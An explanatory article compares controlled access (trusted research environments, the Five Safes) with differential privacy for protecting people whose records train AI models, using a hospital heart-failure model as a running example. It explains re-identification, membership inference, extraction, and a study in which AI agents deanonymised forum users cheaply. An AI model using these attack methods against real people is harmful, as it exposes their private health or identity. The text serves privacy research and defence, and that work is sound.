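# Controlled data access and differential privacy: two ways to protect the people whose data train AI models

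## What contributors risk when a model is trained on their data

In medicine, genetics, official statistics and language modelling, many of the examples that machine-learning models learn from are records of people. A training-data contributor is a person whose record, text, image or genome was used to train a model. There are two main ways to protect contributors. Differential privacy adds calibrated random noise to a computation, so the result is almost the same whether or not any one person's data is included. Controlled access keeps the data exact but allows only approved users to work with it, for approved purposes and under enforceable conditions. They often work in a trusted research environment, a secure computing facility where users can analyse data but cannot take it away.

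Suppose a hospital wants to use the records of 20,000 patients to train a model that predicts heart failure, and then let other hospitals and researchers use the model. The risk to the patients depends on who can see what at each stage, from when their data is collected to when outsiders run the model.

### From collection to release

*SoK* (Staab, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025), a survey of techniques for collecting and keeping less data, works through a very similar case. A hospital gathers data through paper forms, online surveys and medical devices, and has a cloud company train a model that predicts a disease. The survey identifies six points at which an adversary, meaning anyone in a position to misuse what they see, could get access to data or the model. Two of these concern new patients, whose details pass through the system when a doctor requests a prediction. The other four concern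 the contributors: the raw data at collection, the prepared data just before training, any stored copy, and the trained model.

At collection the hospital, as data holder, sees each patient's full record, including name, laboratory results, diagnoses and monitor readings, because it needs this information to treat them. But an employee who looks up a neighbour sees the same record, and so does an intruder on the hospital's network. Before training, staff merge measurements, drop fields the model does not need, and remove names and other direct identifiers, so an intruder at this stage gets less. The hospital will probably keep a copy to improve the model later, and that copy stays exposed for as long as it exists. Training may also involve a researcher or cloud company that works with individual records and might recognise someone or save a file in the wrong place.

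Once a model is released, people who never had access to any record can use something computed from all of them. The hospital can keep the model on its own machines, let outsiders send in a patient's measurements and return a risk score. Or it can hand over the model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, which anyone can then copy. With a hosted model, the hospital can log queries, limit their number and cut off a user who behaves oddly. Someone who holds the weights can query the model without limit on a private computer, inspect its internals, retrain it and pass it on. Tonekaboni, Stempfle and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Patient Privacy in Clinical Foundation Models*, count downloadable weights among the riskier forms of release for this reason, along with unrestricted query interfaces.

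They also say that an ordinary data breach is often an easier way to get patients' information than an attack on a model. So the hospital should worry about its stored copy of that information at least as much as about the model it publishes.

The stage at which a protection applies also determines whom patients still have to trust. Staab and colleagues observe that a defence against a dishonest data collector often also protects against everyone who handles the data or the model later, especially if the full data never leave the patient's own device. A defence aimed only at whoever holds the finished model relies on everyone before that being honest.

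### Why removing names is not enough

De-identified data are records stripped of names and other direct identifiers. UK Biobank, which holds genetic and health data on half a million British volunteers, stores names, addresses, dates of birth and NHS numbers separately from the data it gives researchers. The records researchers receive can still contain long and unusual medical histories, and someone who already knows part of a person's history may be able to use it to find that person's record and learn the rest.

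Sweeney (2013), in *Matching Known Patients to Health Records in Washington State Data*, used newspaper stories to identify patients in hospital records that had no names. For $50 she bought a file of nearly every hospital stay in Washington State in 2011. Its 648,384 records gave each patient's age in months, gender, postcode, hospital, month of discharge and diagnoses. She then searched that year's local newspapers for stories about people in hospital. A report of a motorcycle crash, for example, often gives the rider's name, age and town, the date, and the hospital. Of the 81 people she could look for, 35 matched exactly one record, and a reporter confirmed matches by contacting patients. Each match attached a name to a full list of diagnoses and procedures, which after a car crash might include an alcohol problem that no newspaper had mentioned.

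That result is limited because people whose accidents make the news are easier to find than most, and because Washington's file was more detailed than the main US federal standard for de-identified health data allows. That standard permits only the year of a hospital stay and a shortened postcode. But Sweeney points out that employers and lenders know the same sort of facts about people that newspapers report.

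A different objection from some statisticians is that most datasets cover only part of a population, so a matching record might belong to a stranger with the same characteristics, and the real patient can plausibly deny that it is theirs. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019) quantify this doubt in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*. If a combination of attributes occurs with probability p in a population of n people, the chance that nobody else shares a given person's combination is (1 − p)^(n − 1). Every added attribute makes p smaller and brings this chance closer to 1.

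They applied the method to a case from the 1990s, in which Sweeney had identified the medical record of William Weld, a former governor of Massachusetts, by his date of birth, gender and postcode. Weld had a 58% chance of being unique on those three facts, and the match had a 77% chance of being right (the second figure is higher because a guess between two or three people who share the same facts sometimes succeeds). If the record had also listed his number of children, the match would have been 99.8% certain. They estimate that 99.98% of Americans would be correctly re-identifiable in any dataset with 15 demographic attributes. So although the hospital's 20,000 patients are only a sample of its region, that does little to protect them if their records are detailed.

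Matching a record to a person doesn't require a special database. Goldacre and Morley (2022), in *Better, Broader, Safer*, a review for the British government, write that someone's approximate age, approximate location and the rough date of a treatment are often enough. For a woman, the approximate dates on which she had her children can be enough, and other parents at their school know those.

In March 2026, UK Biobank and its critics disagreed about how serious the risk of re-identification is. Some researchers had accidentally posted de-identified participant data online along with their computer code, and *The Guardian* used such data to find the record of a volunteer who had agreed to the test. Rory Collins, UK Biobank's chief executive, told participants that there was no evidence of anyone being "unwillingly identified", and that the newspaper had succeeded only because the volunteer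 supplied specific health information about herself. Rocher and Morley reply in *UK health data research infrastructure must take privacy risk seriously* that the match needed just two easily known facts. They add that UK guidance treats data as personal if someone could re-identify people in it using public resources and standard investigative techniques, however the data are labelled. Both sides agree that the record was found using facts about the volunteer. Her consent made the test ethical, but a relative or colleague could learn such facts about a participant without consent.

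Free text adds to the risk. Matching it to a person used to take a skilled investigator hours. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 338 profiles from an online forum with the direct identifiers removed. The agents correctly named 67% of the people, and nine in ten of the names they offered were right, at a cost of $1 to $4 per profile. These users had once linked their accounts to their real names, so they were probably easier to identify than most people, and forum posts differ from doctors' notes. Still, matching text to people has become cheap, so hospitals have less reason to rely on its tedium to protect patients' notes.

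### Memorisation, membership inference and extraction

Training adjusts a model's weights until its predictions fit the examples. Ideally the model learns only patterns that hold for patients in general, such as the link between high blood pressure and heart failure, but it can also learn details specific to one patient. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) describes memorisation as a model's ability to store and reproduce specific patterns from its training data, and notes that researchers have not yet agreed on what should count as memorisation in a model of structured health records. One difficulty is that illnesses follow common courses. *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models* (Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model that correctly continues a patient's history may be reproducing that patient's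 record or only the usual pattern of care.

Felix Ritchie writes in *How can we be sure that machine learning models don't inadvertently breach privacy?* that certain types of model hold a copy of some or all of their training data. A nearest-neighbour model is the clearest example. It predicts by looking up the most similar past patients, so a hospital that sent such a model to a clinic would also be sending the patients' records. In a neural network, traces of the training data are spread across the weights, and nobody can find them by reading the model file.

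Memorisation does no harm until someone extracts the information. In a membership inference attack, an attacker uses a model to work out whether a given person's data were in its training set. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) describes a simple version in its catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Training lowers a model's error on the examples it has seen, so an attacker who already has a person's record can run it through the model and check whether the error is unusually low.

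An attacker who already has someone's record can still learn that it was in the training set. How much this reveals depends on which patients' records the hospital used. If the 20,000 records come from every ward, membership shows only that the person was once treated there. If they all come from the heart clinic, it shows that doctors at least suspected heart disease, which might interest an insurer or employer. NIST gives the example of a study of patients with a rare disease, where membership alone has privacy implications.

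Extraction means getting a model to reproduce pieces of its training data, and here the attacker can start with much less information. It can also happen without an attacker. In a realistic hypothetical from Tonekaboni and colleagues, a hospital uses a writing assistant trained on old discharge summaries that still contain identifiers. A doctor starts a sentence about a cardiology follow-up, and the assistant completes it with another patient's name and a telephone number. The doctor accepts the suggestion, and one patient's details end up in another's chart.

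Extraction of this kind mainly threatens contributors to models that generate text, images or whole patient histories. A heart-failure model that returns a single score can't reproduce anyone's notes, but someone who knows part of a contributor's record can still use the model to work out a sensitive field, such as a diagnosis. NIST lists this as a separate attack, called attribute inference.

Output that looks like a real record is weak evidence of a leak by itself. Tonekaboni and colleagues warn that language models sometimes produce text nearly identical to a document that was never in their training data, so a researcher has to compare the output with the training set before calling it a leak. Outsiders don't have the training set, so they may use membership inference to sort real records from invented ones. NIST adds that models sometimes attach private information to the wrong person.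 That person can still be harmed, for example if an employer wrongly believes they are ill.

### Controlling access and limiting inference

Controlled access and differential privacy address different parts of this problem. NIST's *Threat Models for Differential Privacy*, by Joseph Near and David Darais, distinguishes security, which controls who may access data, from privacy in a narrower sense, which concerns what anyone can infer from a release. Security mechanisms don't guarantee any limit on what people can learn from data once they have it. Differential privacy limits what people can infer from a computation's output, but it protects only that output, not the original records if someone hacks the server that holds them.

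If the hospital trains its model with differential privacy and publishes the weights, there is a mathematical limit on what anyone can learn from them about any one patient's record, however long they probe. The 20,000 records on the hospital's server remain as exposed as before. If the hospital instead puts the records in a trusted research environment, where vetted researchers train an ordinary model, outsiders cannot get at the records unless the facility's security fails. But if the hospital then releases the model, it could reveal whatever it memorised, and the rules about who could enter the facility would not prevent that.

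One form of differential privacy does protect against a break-in. In what Near and Darais call the local model, each person adds noise to their own data before handing them over, so the collector never holds an exact record and a thief would find only noisy ones. The combined noise makes the answers much less accurate, so organisations typically do not use the local model for machine learning. A hospital could hardly use it anyway, since its doctors need exact blood results. It would use the central model, in which a trusted party holds the exact data and adds noise only to the outputs.

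### What counts as utility

Protection reduces utility, which is how well data or a model serve their purpose. Staab and colleagues and NIST both note that researchers usually measure utility as accuracy on some task. For the hospital, that would be how well the model separates patients who go on to develop heart failure from those who don't. Accuracy matters a great deal here because a missed case may lead to a preventable death. It is also the part of utility that the noise in differential privacy most directly reduces.

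But a researcher also needs freedom to explore. If she finds that the model does badly for patients on a particular drug, she will want to open those patients' records, look for coding errors and ask questions that nobody planned. Differential privacy makes this awkward, since each further answer drawn from the data weakens the overall guarantee. Inside a trusted research environment she can work with exact records, and Ritchie credits these facilities with giving researchers great flexibility. She must first get access, though, and Goldacre and Morley found researchers "deeply frustrated" by data they could not reach and by slow approval procedures.

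The hospital also wants other people to use the trained model, which is harder to manage under controlled access. Staff at a trusted research environment inspect everything a researcher wants to take out. In a table of patients' ages, they can see whether a row identifies someone. A trained model may contain so many numbers that some combination is almost certainly unique to one patient, and, as Ritchie explains, staff have no clear rule for deciding whether that matters. They may release a model that contains patients' data, or refuse to release a harmless one that other clinics could have used.

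## The case for differential privacy

Staff at a trusted research environment have no clear rule for deciding whether a trained model reveals its contributors' data. Supporters of differential privacy think they can supply one. They prove, without inspecting the finished model, that its training procedure would have been almost as likely to produce any given result if one contributor had stayed out. Nobody can then learn much about a patient from the model that they couldn't have learned if it had been trained without her data.

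### The definition

Dwork, McSherry and colleagues published the idea in 2006, in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, and called it ε-indistinguishability. In the form most researchers now use, a randomised computation M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

for every set S of possible results and every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′. Two datasets are neighbours if they are identical except that one of them includes one more person's data. M(D) is the result of running the computation on D, which varies from run to run because of the noise, and P is the probability over that noise alone. S can be anything an outsider might see, such as a published count above 50, or a model that gives a particular patient a high risk score. D and D′ can swap places, so one person's data can neither raise nor lower the chance of any result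 by much.

How much one person's data can change the chance of a result depends mainly on epsilon (ε). The data can multiply that chance by at most e^ε, which is 1.11 at ε = 0.1, 2.72 at ε = 1 and 2,981 at ε = 8. Epsilon must be above zero for the result to be useful. If a hospital with 20,000 patients chose a value far below 1/20,000, replacing every patient's data, one patient at a time, would still hardly change the chance of any result, so the output would carry almost no information about the patients as a group.

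In the journal version of the paper, Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2017) explain why they limit the ratio of the two probabilities and not just the difference. Suppose the hospital published each patient's full record with a probability of 1 in 100,000. Including any one patient would change the chance of any result by only 0.00001, but with 20,000 patients, the hospital would have an 18% chance of exposing at least one. The original definition, which had no δ, rules this scheme out at every ε. If a patient is not in the data, her record has zero probability of appearing in the output, so a limit on the ratio requires that probability to be zero when she is in the data too.

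Delta (δ) relaxes this. The scheme passes with δ = 0.00001, so researchers want δ to be well below one divided by the number of contributors. They accept the relaxation because it lets them use Gaussian noise, which is drawn from a bell curve and suits the thousands of repeated steps in training a neural network. They call the guarantee pure differential privacy when δ is zero.

### A count with added noise

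Suppose the hospital wants to publish how many of its patients have a certain heart defect. Adding or removing one patient changes the count by at most 1. Dwork and colleagues call this largest possible change the sensitivity of the calculation, and they scale the noise to it. The hospital adds a random number y to the count, drawn from a Laplace distribution with probability density proportional to e^(−ε|y|), which peaks sharply at zero and falls on both sides.

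To see why this works, suppose the true count is 20 with a particular patient and 19 without her. Any number the hospital publishes is at most 1 closer to one of these counts than to the other. The probability of publishing that number therefore differs between the two cases by a factor of at most e^ε, as the definition requires.

The standard deviation of the noise is √2/ε, which is about 1.4 patients at ε = 1 and about 14 at ε = 0.1. An error of 14 hardly matters in a count of 10,000, but it would make a count of 20 useless. With that much noise, a true count of 20 would be published as a negative number about one time in fifteen. The amount of noise doesn't depend on how many patients the hospital has, so differential privacy reduces accuracy much less when the groups are large.

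Differential privacy also reduces accuracy less for some calculations than for others. If the hospital sorts its patients into a hundred age and sex groups and publishes the count for each, every count needs only as much noise as a single count would, because each patient affects only one of them. The largest bill any patient received is much harder to publish, because a single patient can change it enormously.

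### Why supporters trust the guarantee

De-identification depends on guessing what outsiders know. Washington State's hospital file looked anonymous until someone compared it with newspaper stories. The definition of differential privacy does not refer to the attacker's knowledge. Dwork and colleagues write that the attacker may know both D and D′ in full and still be unable to tell with any confidence which one the hospital used.

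The guarantee also holds whatever outsiders later do with a trained model, including copying it, retraining it or attacking it with a method nobody has invented yet, as long as they don't go back to the patients' records. Cyffers (2025), in *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy*, argues that this matters especially for machine learning, because researchers still don't fully understand how models memorise. A model that passes a safety test based on today's attacks may still be vulnerable to attacks developed in the next five years.

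The third property is composition. If the hospital makes several releases from the same records, their epsilons add up, even if it chose the later ones after seeing the earlier results. Ten counts at ε = 0.1 have a combined ε of at most 1. This is why researchers call ε a privacy budget, and a hospital that sets a total in advance must stop answering questions once it reaches that total. Composition also applies to hospitals that don't coordinate. If two hospitals share some patients and each publishes results at the same ε, the patients who attended both have a guarantee of 2ε.

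A common older method, k-anonymity, blurs a dataset until every record matches at least k − 1 others on the attributes an outsider might know. Cyffers points out that applying it twice to the same data can make people identifiable again, because someone can compare the two versions.

*Differential Privacy: An Economic Method for Choosing Epsilon* (2014) states the promise in economic terms, showing that ε limits how much a person's expected costs can rise because she took part. Suppose a patient who stays out of the dataset can expect the published results to cost her £100, perhaps through more expensive insurance. If she joins under pure differential privacy, her expected cost is at most about £111 at ε = 0.1 and about £272 at ε = 1.

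### What epsilon means for an attacker

Membership inference gives a more direct reading. The true positive rate of such an attack is the share of real contributors whom the attacker correctly flags, and the false positive rate is the share of other people whom the attacker flags by mistake. Kulynych and Honkela (2026), in *On Choosing the μ Parameter in Gaussian Differential Privacy*, show that the definition amounts to a limit on this attack:

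true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ

The limit applies even to an attacker who knows the training procedure and every record but one. When ε = 1 and δ is close to zero, an attacker who tolerates a 1% false positive rate can identify at most about 2.7% of contributors.

If the hospital's 20,000 contributors live in a region of a million people, such an attacker would flag at most 544 of them, along with 9,800 people who were never in the data. A flagged person would have about a 5% chance of being a contributor, compared with 2% for anyone picked at random, so an employer could do very little with the result.

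At ε = 8 the same calculation gives a limit of 2,981%, which is meaningless because it exceeds 100%. Much of the debate about differential privacy in machine learning is about this gap between ε = 1 and ε = 8.

### Training a neural network with noise

*Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) explains why training a neural network as usual and then adding noise to the finished weights doesn't work as a way to make it private. Nobody has a useful estimate of how much one example can change the final weights, so the hospital would have to assume the worst case, and adding that much noise would make the model useless.

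Their method, DP-SGD, adds noise during training instead. Ordinary training repeats a small step many times. Each step takes a batch of examples and computes a gradient for each example, which is a list of numbers showing how to adjust every weight to reduce the error on that example. It then averages the gradients and adjusts the weights accordingly. DP-SGD changes this step as follows.

1. Pick a random batch, giving each of the N records the same probability L/N of being in it, so that a batch holds L records on average.
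2. Compute the gradient for each record separately and clip it. If its length is greater than a fixed limit C, shrink it to length C. In symbols, g becomes g / max(1, ‖g‖/C).
3. Add up the clipped gradients, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every number in the total, and divide by L.
4. Move the weights a small distance in the direction that this noisy average indicates.
5. Record how much of the privacy budget the step used.

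Clipping limits how far any one patient can move the total gradient, which is called the patient's sensitivity. Without clipping, a man with an unusual medical history might produce a gradient fifty times longer than the limit and move the model towards his own record. With C = 1 and σ = 4, he can move the total by at most 1 in any direction, and noise with a standard deviation of 4 hides his contribution. But if the gradients of 200 patients in the batch all point the same way because the patients share a link between blood pressure and heart failure, they can move the total by up to 200, so the model can still learn patterns that many patients share.

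Each step leaks a little information, so the last item on the list, the accounting, is essential. Abadi and colleagues also devised a more precise accounting method, the moments accountant. In their example, each batch contains 1% of the data, σ is 4, δ is 0.00001 and training runs for 10,000 steps. For the hospital, this would mean about 200 patients per batch, with each patient included about a hundred times. For the same training with the same noise, the moments accountant gives ε ≈ 1.26, compared with ε ≈ 9.34 from the best earlier method.

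A reported ε is an upper limit on the leak, and it can fall when someone finds a better proof, even though the model hasn't changed. With the new accounting, ε grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps, so training four times as long about doubles it.

Differential privacy's guarantee holds against an attacker who has the model's weights and controls some or all of the other training examples. This is the strongest argument for using DP-SGD when a hospital wants to publish a model for anyone to download, because the hospital has no other way to put a mathematical limit on what strangers can extract from the weights. However, training with DP-SGD makes the model less accurate.

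### Who adds the noise

A hospital that runs DP-SGD on its own records is using the central model. Social scientists were using the local model, in which people add noise to their own answers, decades before anyone defined differential privacy. In randomised response, a method from 1965, a person asked an embarrassing yes-or-no question secretly tosses a coin. If it lands heads, she tells the truth. If it lands tails, she tosses again, and the second toss determines her answer. Anyone who sees a "yes" therefore knows that it may have come from the coin toss. She gives the true answer 75% of the time, so ε = ln 3, or about 1.1.

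The extra noise in the local model makes counts much less accurate. Suppose 20,000 people answer such a question with pure differential privacy at ε = 1. If a trusted collector counts the true answers and adds Laplace noise once, the standard deviation of the error is 1.4 people. If everyone randomises their own answer, it is about 136 people, based on the formulas in Dwork and colleagues' paper. According to NIST, Apple used the local model to estimate which emojis were popular and got useful results only for the most popular ones.

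There are compromises between the two. In one, people add a little noise to their data and send it through a partly trusted intermediary, which mixes it with other people's data and adds more noise. In another, cryptography lets a group compute on data that none of them can read, so they can add noise once without a trusted collector. NIST warns that this second approach is usually several orders of magnitude slower than ordinary computation.

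The choice of model can also lead to very different reported values of ε for two systems with identical noise. In federated learning, contributors keep their data on their own devices or servers and send only updates to a central server. Cyffers explains that if each of n contributors adds enough noise for a local guarantee of ε, the model the server releases has a central guarantee of about ε/√n. With 10,000 contributors, an operator could truthfully report ε = 8 to people who don't trust the server and about ε = 0.08 to people who do.

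### Whose data one guarantee covers

Every differential privacy guarantee covers a particular privacy unit. Abadi and colleagues protected one image and its label at a time, which is enough if each image comes from a different person. In hospital data, one patient often has several records. If the hospital stores each admission as a separate record and trains with ε = 1 per record, a patient with one admission gets ε = 1, but a patient with three gets the weaker guarantee of ε = 3. Under pure differential privacy, the highest possible detection rate at a 1% false positive rate then rises from 2.7% to about 20%. With five admissions there is no useful limit, so the sickest patients, who have the most to hide, get the least protection.

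*Training-Free Private Synthesis with Validation* (Ito, Hsu and Ogata, 2026), a paper on sharing data about schoolchildren, rejects guarantees of this kind as arguably unethical because they protect people unequally. It instead treats all of one person's data as the unit to protect. The hospital could do the same by computing and clipping one gradient per patient instead of one per admission. This would make the model less accurate, because a patient with twenty admissions would have no more influence on it than a patient with one.

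The meaning of "one person's data" also varies. Some researchers compare a dataset with and without a person. Others keep the size fixed and swap one person for another, which counts as a removal and an addition, so a guarantee of ε in the first sense may be as weak as 2ε in the second. Two published epsilons are directly comparable only if they use the same unit and definition.

### What the guarantee leaves out

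Differential privacy doesn't stop people from using facts about a population to draw conclusions about an individual. In an example from Dwork and colleagues, an attacker knows that Alice smokes. A study finds that smoking is strongly linked to lung disease, and the attacker concludes that she is at high risk. This may harm Alice, but the attacker would have reached the same conclusion if she hadn't joined the study. Supporters don't count this as a breach, since the study was done to find such links. That may be little comfort to a patient who worries about what her insurer will learn.

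One person's information is harder to separate from other people's when their data are related. Domingo-Ferrer, Sánchez and Blanco-Justicia (2020), in *The Limits of Differential Privacy*, say that the guarantee assumes independent records. Relatives share genes, so if Alice's mother and two brothers are in a genetic study, removing Alice's record doesn't remove everything the study holds about her. Differential privacy can protect the family as a group, but for a group of four the guarantee weakens from ε to 4ε.

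The problem is more serious when a model predicts what people want to hide. Cyffers discusses systems that treat only the label as private, such as whether someone clicked on an advertisement or has a severe disease, and everything else about the person as public. If the model is accurate, those public facts reveal the label. Cyffers calls this "privacy-washing" and argues that no privacy framework can protect information the model is built to infer.

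Finally, the guarantee covers only the data used in the noisy training. Many developers train a model on public data without noise and then use DP-SGD for a shorter second stage on private data. The public stage makes the model much more accurate. *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues, 2025) reproduces results in which it raises the score on a standard image test from 57% to 95% at ε = 1. But the people whose photographs or writing were used in the first stage get no protection from the second, and "public" often means only that someone could download the data. Cyffers says that if a patient's details appear in both sets, an honest account has to include both.

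### The dispute over large epsilons

Critics accept the mathematics but object that people who use differential privacy choose values of ε at which it guarantees almost nothing. Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues cite the standard advice to keep ε at or below 1, and note that well-known work on neural networks used values between 2 and 8, while some technology companies went higher. They also object to the choice of δ. Abadi and colleagues set it at 0.00001, half of 1/50,000, for a dataset of 50,000 images. At that value, the formula alone would allow a system that sometimes publishes a whole record.

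The same three critics and a new co-author extended the argument in *A Critical Review on the Use (and Misuse) of Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (Blanco-Justicia, Sánchez and colleagues, 2022). They translate ε = 8 into randomised response, where a person answering a yes-or-no question would tell the truth 99.97% of the time and so have almost no protection.

They also trained an image classifier with no protection and attacked it with a standard set of membership inference methods. The attacker's advantage, which is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, was 0.64. When they retrained the classifier with two ordinary techniques for reducing overfitting, the advantage fell to 0.10 and accuracy on new images rose from 67% to 72%. DP-SGD reduced the advantage by about as much, but it also reduced accuracy and required much more computation. They conclude that differential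 privacy at these settings is little more than conventional noise addition, and that developers should test what it achieves instead of relying on the formula.

The experiments show that a hospital should prevent overfitting whatever else it does. They are weaker evidence that it can do without DP-SGD, because a test shows only that certain attacks failed, as Blanco-Justicia and colleagues acknowledge. A stronger attack might succeed. *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* (2026) describes two attacks on genomic models in a challenge run by NIST. On a model trained at ε = 200, a well-known attack found no contributors at a 1% false positive rate, so a developer who tried only that attack would have thought the model safe. An attack that combined several signals found 31%. At ε = 10, neither attack found anyone. The reported detection rates are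 all multiples of one thirteenth, which suggests a small test. Still, the results also complicate the case for differential privacy, because the formula gives no useful limit at either setting, yet the noise at ε = 10 stopped both attacks.

Gomez and colleagues' explanation is that a single pair of numbers, ε and δ, is a poor summary of what DP-SGD does. For an image classifier trained at ε = 8 and δ = 0.00001, someone who knew only those two numbers could not rule out an attack that finds 99.95% of contributors at a 10% false positive rate. A full calculation for the noise actually used shows that no attack can find more than 61% at that rate.

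They propose reporting a different number, μ, from a variant called Gaussian differential privacy. Imagine drawing one number from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and having to say whether the curve is centred on 0 or on μ. A system has a guarantee of μ if detecting a contributor is at least as hard as that. The limit on an attack is then

true positive rate ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(false positive rate) + μ)

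where Φ(x) is the probability that a draw from the curve centred on 0 falls below x. The table shows the largest share of contributors that any attack could find at a 1% false positive rate. The middle column uses ε alone. The right-hand column applies this formula to the values of μ that Gomez and colleagues list for Gaussian noise at δ = 0.00001.

| ε | Limit from ε alone | Limit for Gaussian noise |
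|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 3.4% |
| 4 | 55% | 8.0% |
| 8 | Nearly 100% | 26% |

With Gaussian noise, ε = 8 does give some protection, contrary to what critics say. They compare it with randomised response, which is the worst system that ε = 8 allows, and DP-SGD is much better than that. They also object that δ allows a system to occasionally publish a whole record, but such a system can't have a Gaussian guarantee, and DP-SGD has one. Still, the 26% limit is weak, because an attacker could be 26 times as likely to flag a contributor as a non-contributor, compared with twice as likely at ε = 1.

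Gaussian noise also protects less well against an attacker who wants to be certain about a few people. Kulynych and Honkela calculate that at μ = 1, which corresponds to an ε of a little over 4, an attack with a 1% false positive rate could flag contributors at up to 9 times the rate of other people. At a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, the ratio could reach 55. Pure differential privacy at ε = 1 would limit it to 2.7 in both cases. To match a pure guarantee, they advise setting μ to about a fifth of its ε, which is stricter than most training in the literature.

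Cyffers also defends large epsilons with an example that has many possible answers. Suppose people use randomised response to report their favourite emoji out of 3,790. At ε = ln 3, which is enough for a yes-or-no question, they would give a false answer 99.92% of the time. For them to give the true answer 75% of the time, as with the two coins, ε has to be about 9.3. Cyffers concludes that a large ε can still mean real protection.

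The comparison is too generous, though. In the yes-or-no survey, an observer starts with even odds and ends up 75% sure. With the emoji, the observer starts with a 1 in 3,790 chance and also ends up 75% sure, so learns far more. The argument works better for extraction. If an attacker has a one-in-a-billion chance of guessing a patient's entire record, multiplying that by e^8 brings it to about three in a million. A large ε can therefore protect people quite well against reconstruction of their records but poorly against membership inference, where the attacker may start with even odds. The hospital should worry more about large values if being in the dataset is itself a secret, as it would be for an HIV clinic's patients.

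Supporters of differential privacy disagree about what to report. Gomez and colleagues want to report μ, partly because epsilons computed with different deltas can't be compared. For Gaussian noise, ε = 8 with δ = 10⁻⁹ is more private than ε = 6 with δ = 10⁻⁵. Cyffers would keep ε and δ as the common format and pay attention only to the order of magnitude. Cyffers thinks the pressure to publish small numbers has done harm because it rewards researchers whose privacy accounting omits things such as pretraining data or a server that contributors have to trust. A system whose ε is larger but covers everything may protect people better.

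A hospital still needs a way to choose ε. *An Economic Method for Choosing Epsilon* reported in 2014 that researchers had used values from 0.01 to 7 with little justification, and Pathiraja and Reiter (2026), in *Setting the Privacy Budget in Differential Privacy by Bounding Adversaries' Odds*, write that there is still no standard approach. They suggest that an organisation first decide how much a release may improve an attacker's odds of learning something sensitive, such as a medical condition, about a person who took part, compared with a person who didn't. It might accept a doubling if the attacker had no reason beforehand to think participants differed from other people, and a larger increase if the attacker already thought participants were much less likely to have the condition. The organisation then calculates the ε that each limit allows and uses the smallest. Their method is for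 published statistics under pure differential privacy, so a hospital training a neural network with Gaussian noise would have to adapt it.

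## The case for controlled access

A hospital that keeps exact records in a restricted environment decides which researchers may use them, for what purpose, where they may work and what they may take away. It adds no noise, so it doesn't have to choose an ε. Supporters of controlled access think an institution is better placed to decide about access than to choose an ε, since it can look at the actual researchers and projects. They also think a lot of medical research can't be done any other way.

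### What researchers can do with exact data

Suppose 12 of the hospital's 20,000 patients have a rare inherited form of heart failure, and a researcher in a trusted research environment notices that her model gives three of them a low risk score. She opens their records. One has the wrong diagnosis code, and the other two stopped taking a certain drug shortly before they fell ill. She hadn't planned to study that drug, but she can now get exact answers about who else stopped taking it, when, and at what dose.

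With differential privacy she would have to give up most of this. If she wanted 30 different counts and the hospital split a total ε of 1 equally between them, the noise in each count would have a standard deviation of about 42 patients, while the group has only 12. She also couldn't open the three records. The example does favour controlled access, since noise of that size would hardly matter if she were counting patients with high blood pressure across the whole hospital.

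Goldacre and Morley start from the same need for detail. They consider several ways of making patient records less revealing and find problems with each. Deleting sensitive codes, such as those for mental illness, obstructs research on those conditions. Giving researchers only a sample of patients makes subtle effects harder to detect. They think adding noise to the data has a role, but that it is complex and would first need a substantial research programme. For example, random changes to dates could put a prescription before the illness it was for. This criticism doesn't apply to DP-SGD, which adds no noise to the records themselves.

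They are just as critical of what the National Health Service (NHS) was mostly doing instead, which was to remove names, sign contracts and send out copies of the data. Officials were anxious about approving each copy, so approval was slow, and the system couldn't cope with many more users. Patients weren't reassured either. Two national programmes to collect family doctors' records, in 2013 and 2021, met so much opposition that about three million people had opted out by the end of 2021. The government revived the second programme by promising that researchers would use the detailed data only inside a trusted research environment.

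Goldacre and Morley want no more than three such environments for national NHS data, and faster approval for the researchers who use them. They argue that privacy and access can improve together, because an institution that can see what researchers are doing can safely let more of them in.

### The Five Safes

Most British trusted research environments organise their rules around a framework called the Five Safes. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) developed it in 2003 to describe its own secure laboratory. Desai, Ritchie and Welpton, in *Five Safes*, set out five questions for anyone who controls access to data. In slightly different words, they are:

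- **Safe projects:** is this an appropriate use of the data?
- **Safe people:** will these researchers use the data properly?
- **Safe settings:** does the place where they work limit unauthorised use?
- **Safe data:** how easily could someone identify a person from the data?
- **Safe outputs:** could the results reveal something about a person?

The names are a little misleading, because "safe data" doesn't have to be harmless. Each of the five is a scale, and an institution can score low on one if it is strict on the others. If the hospital puts a file on its website, it can't control who uses it, why or where, so the file must contain very little detail. If it lets ten trained researchers work in a locked-down system, the same file can include dates, diagnoses and test results.

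Desai and colleagues advise taking the questions one at a time and assuming, for each, that the others have good answers. For example, a panel asked whether a university may study heart failure with these records would assume the computer system is secure and decide only whether that purpose is acceptable. The hospital then considers all five questions together. If it has no secure system, it turns down the plan without reopening the question of purpose.

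The framework doesn't rank the five, but Ritchie, in *The ‘Five Safes’*, says that best practice is to settle the people, the purpose and the setting first, and to remove detail from the data only if some risk remains. Differential privacy, by contrast, gives the same guarantee whoever receives the result. Desai and colleagues trace a similar difference between older methods to assumptions about users. Those who anonymise data assume that users can't be relied on to help protect it, while those who ask users to sign an agreement assume that they can. Differential privacy is built on the strongest form of the first assumption, that anyone who sees a result could be an attacker.

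Some laws now follow the framework's approach. Britain's Digital Economy Act 2017 requires officials to consider the purpose, the people and the setting when they decide whether they may disclose data for research. South Australia's 2016 act on sharing government data goes further and includes the Five Safes themselves.

### From application to release

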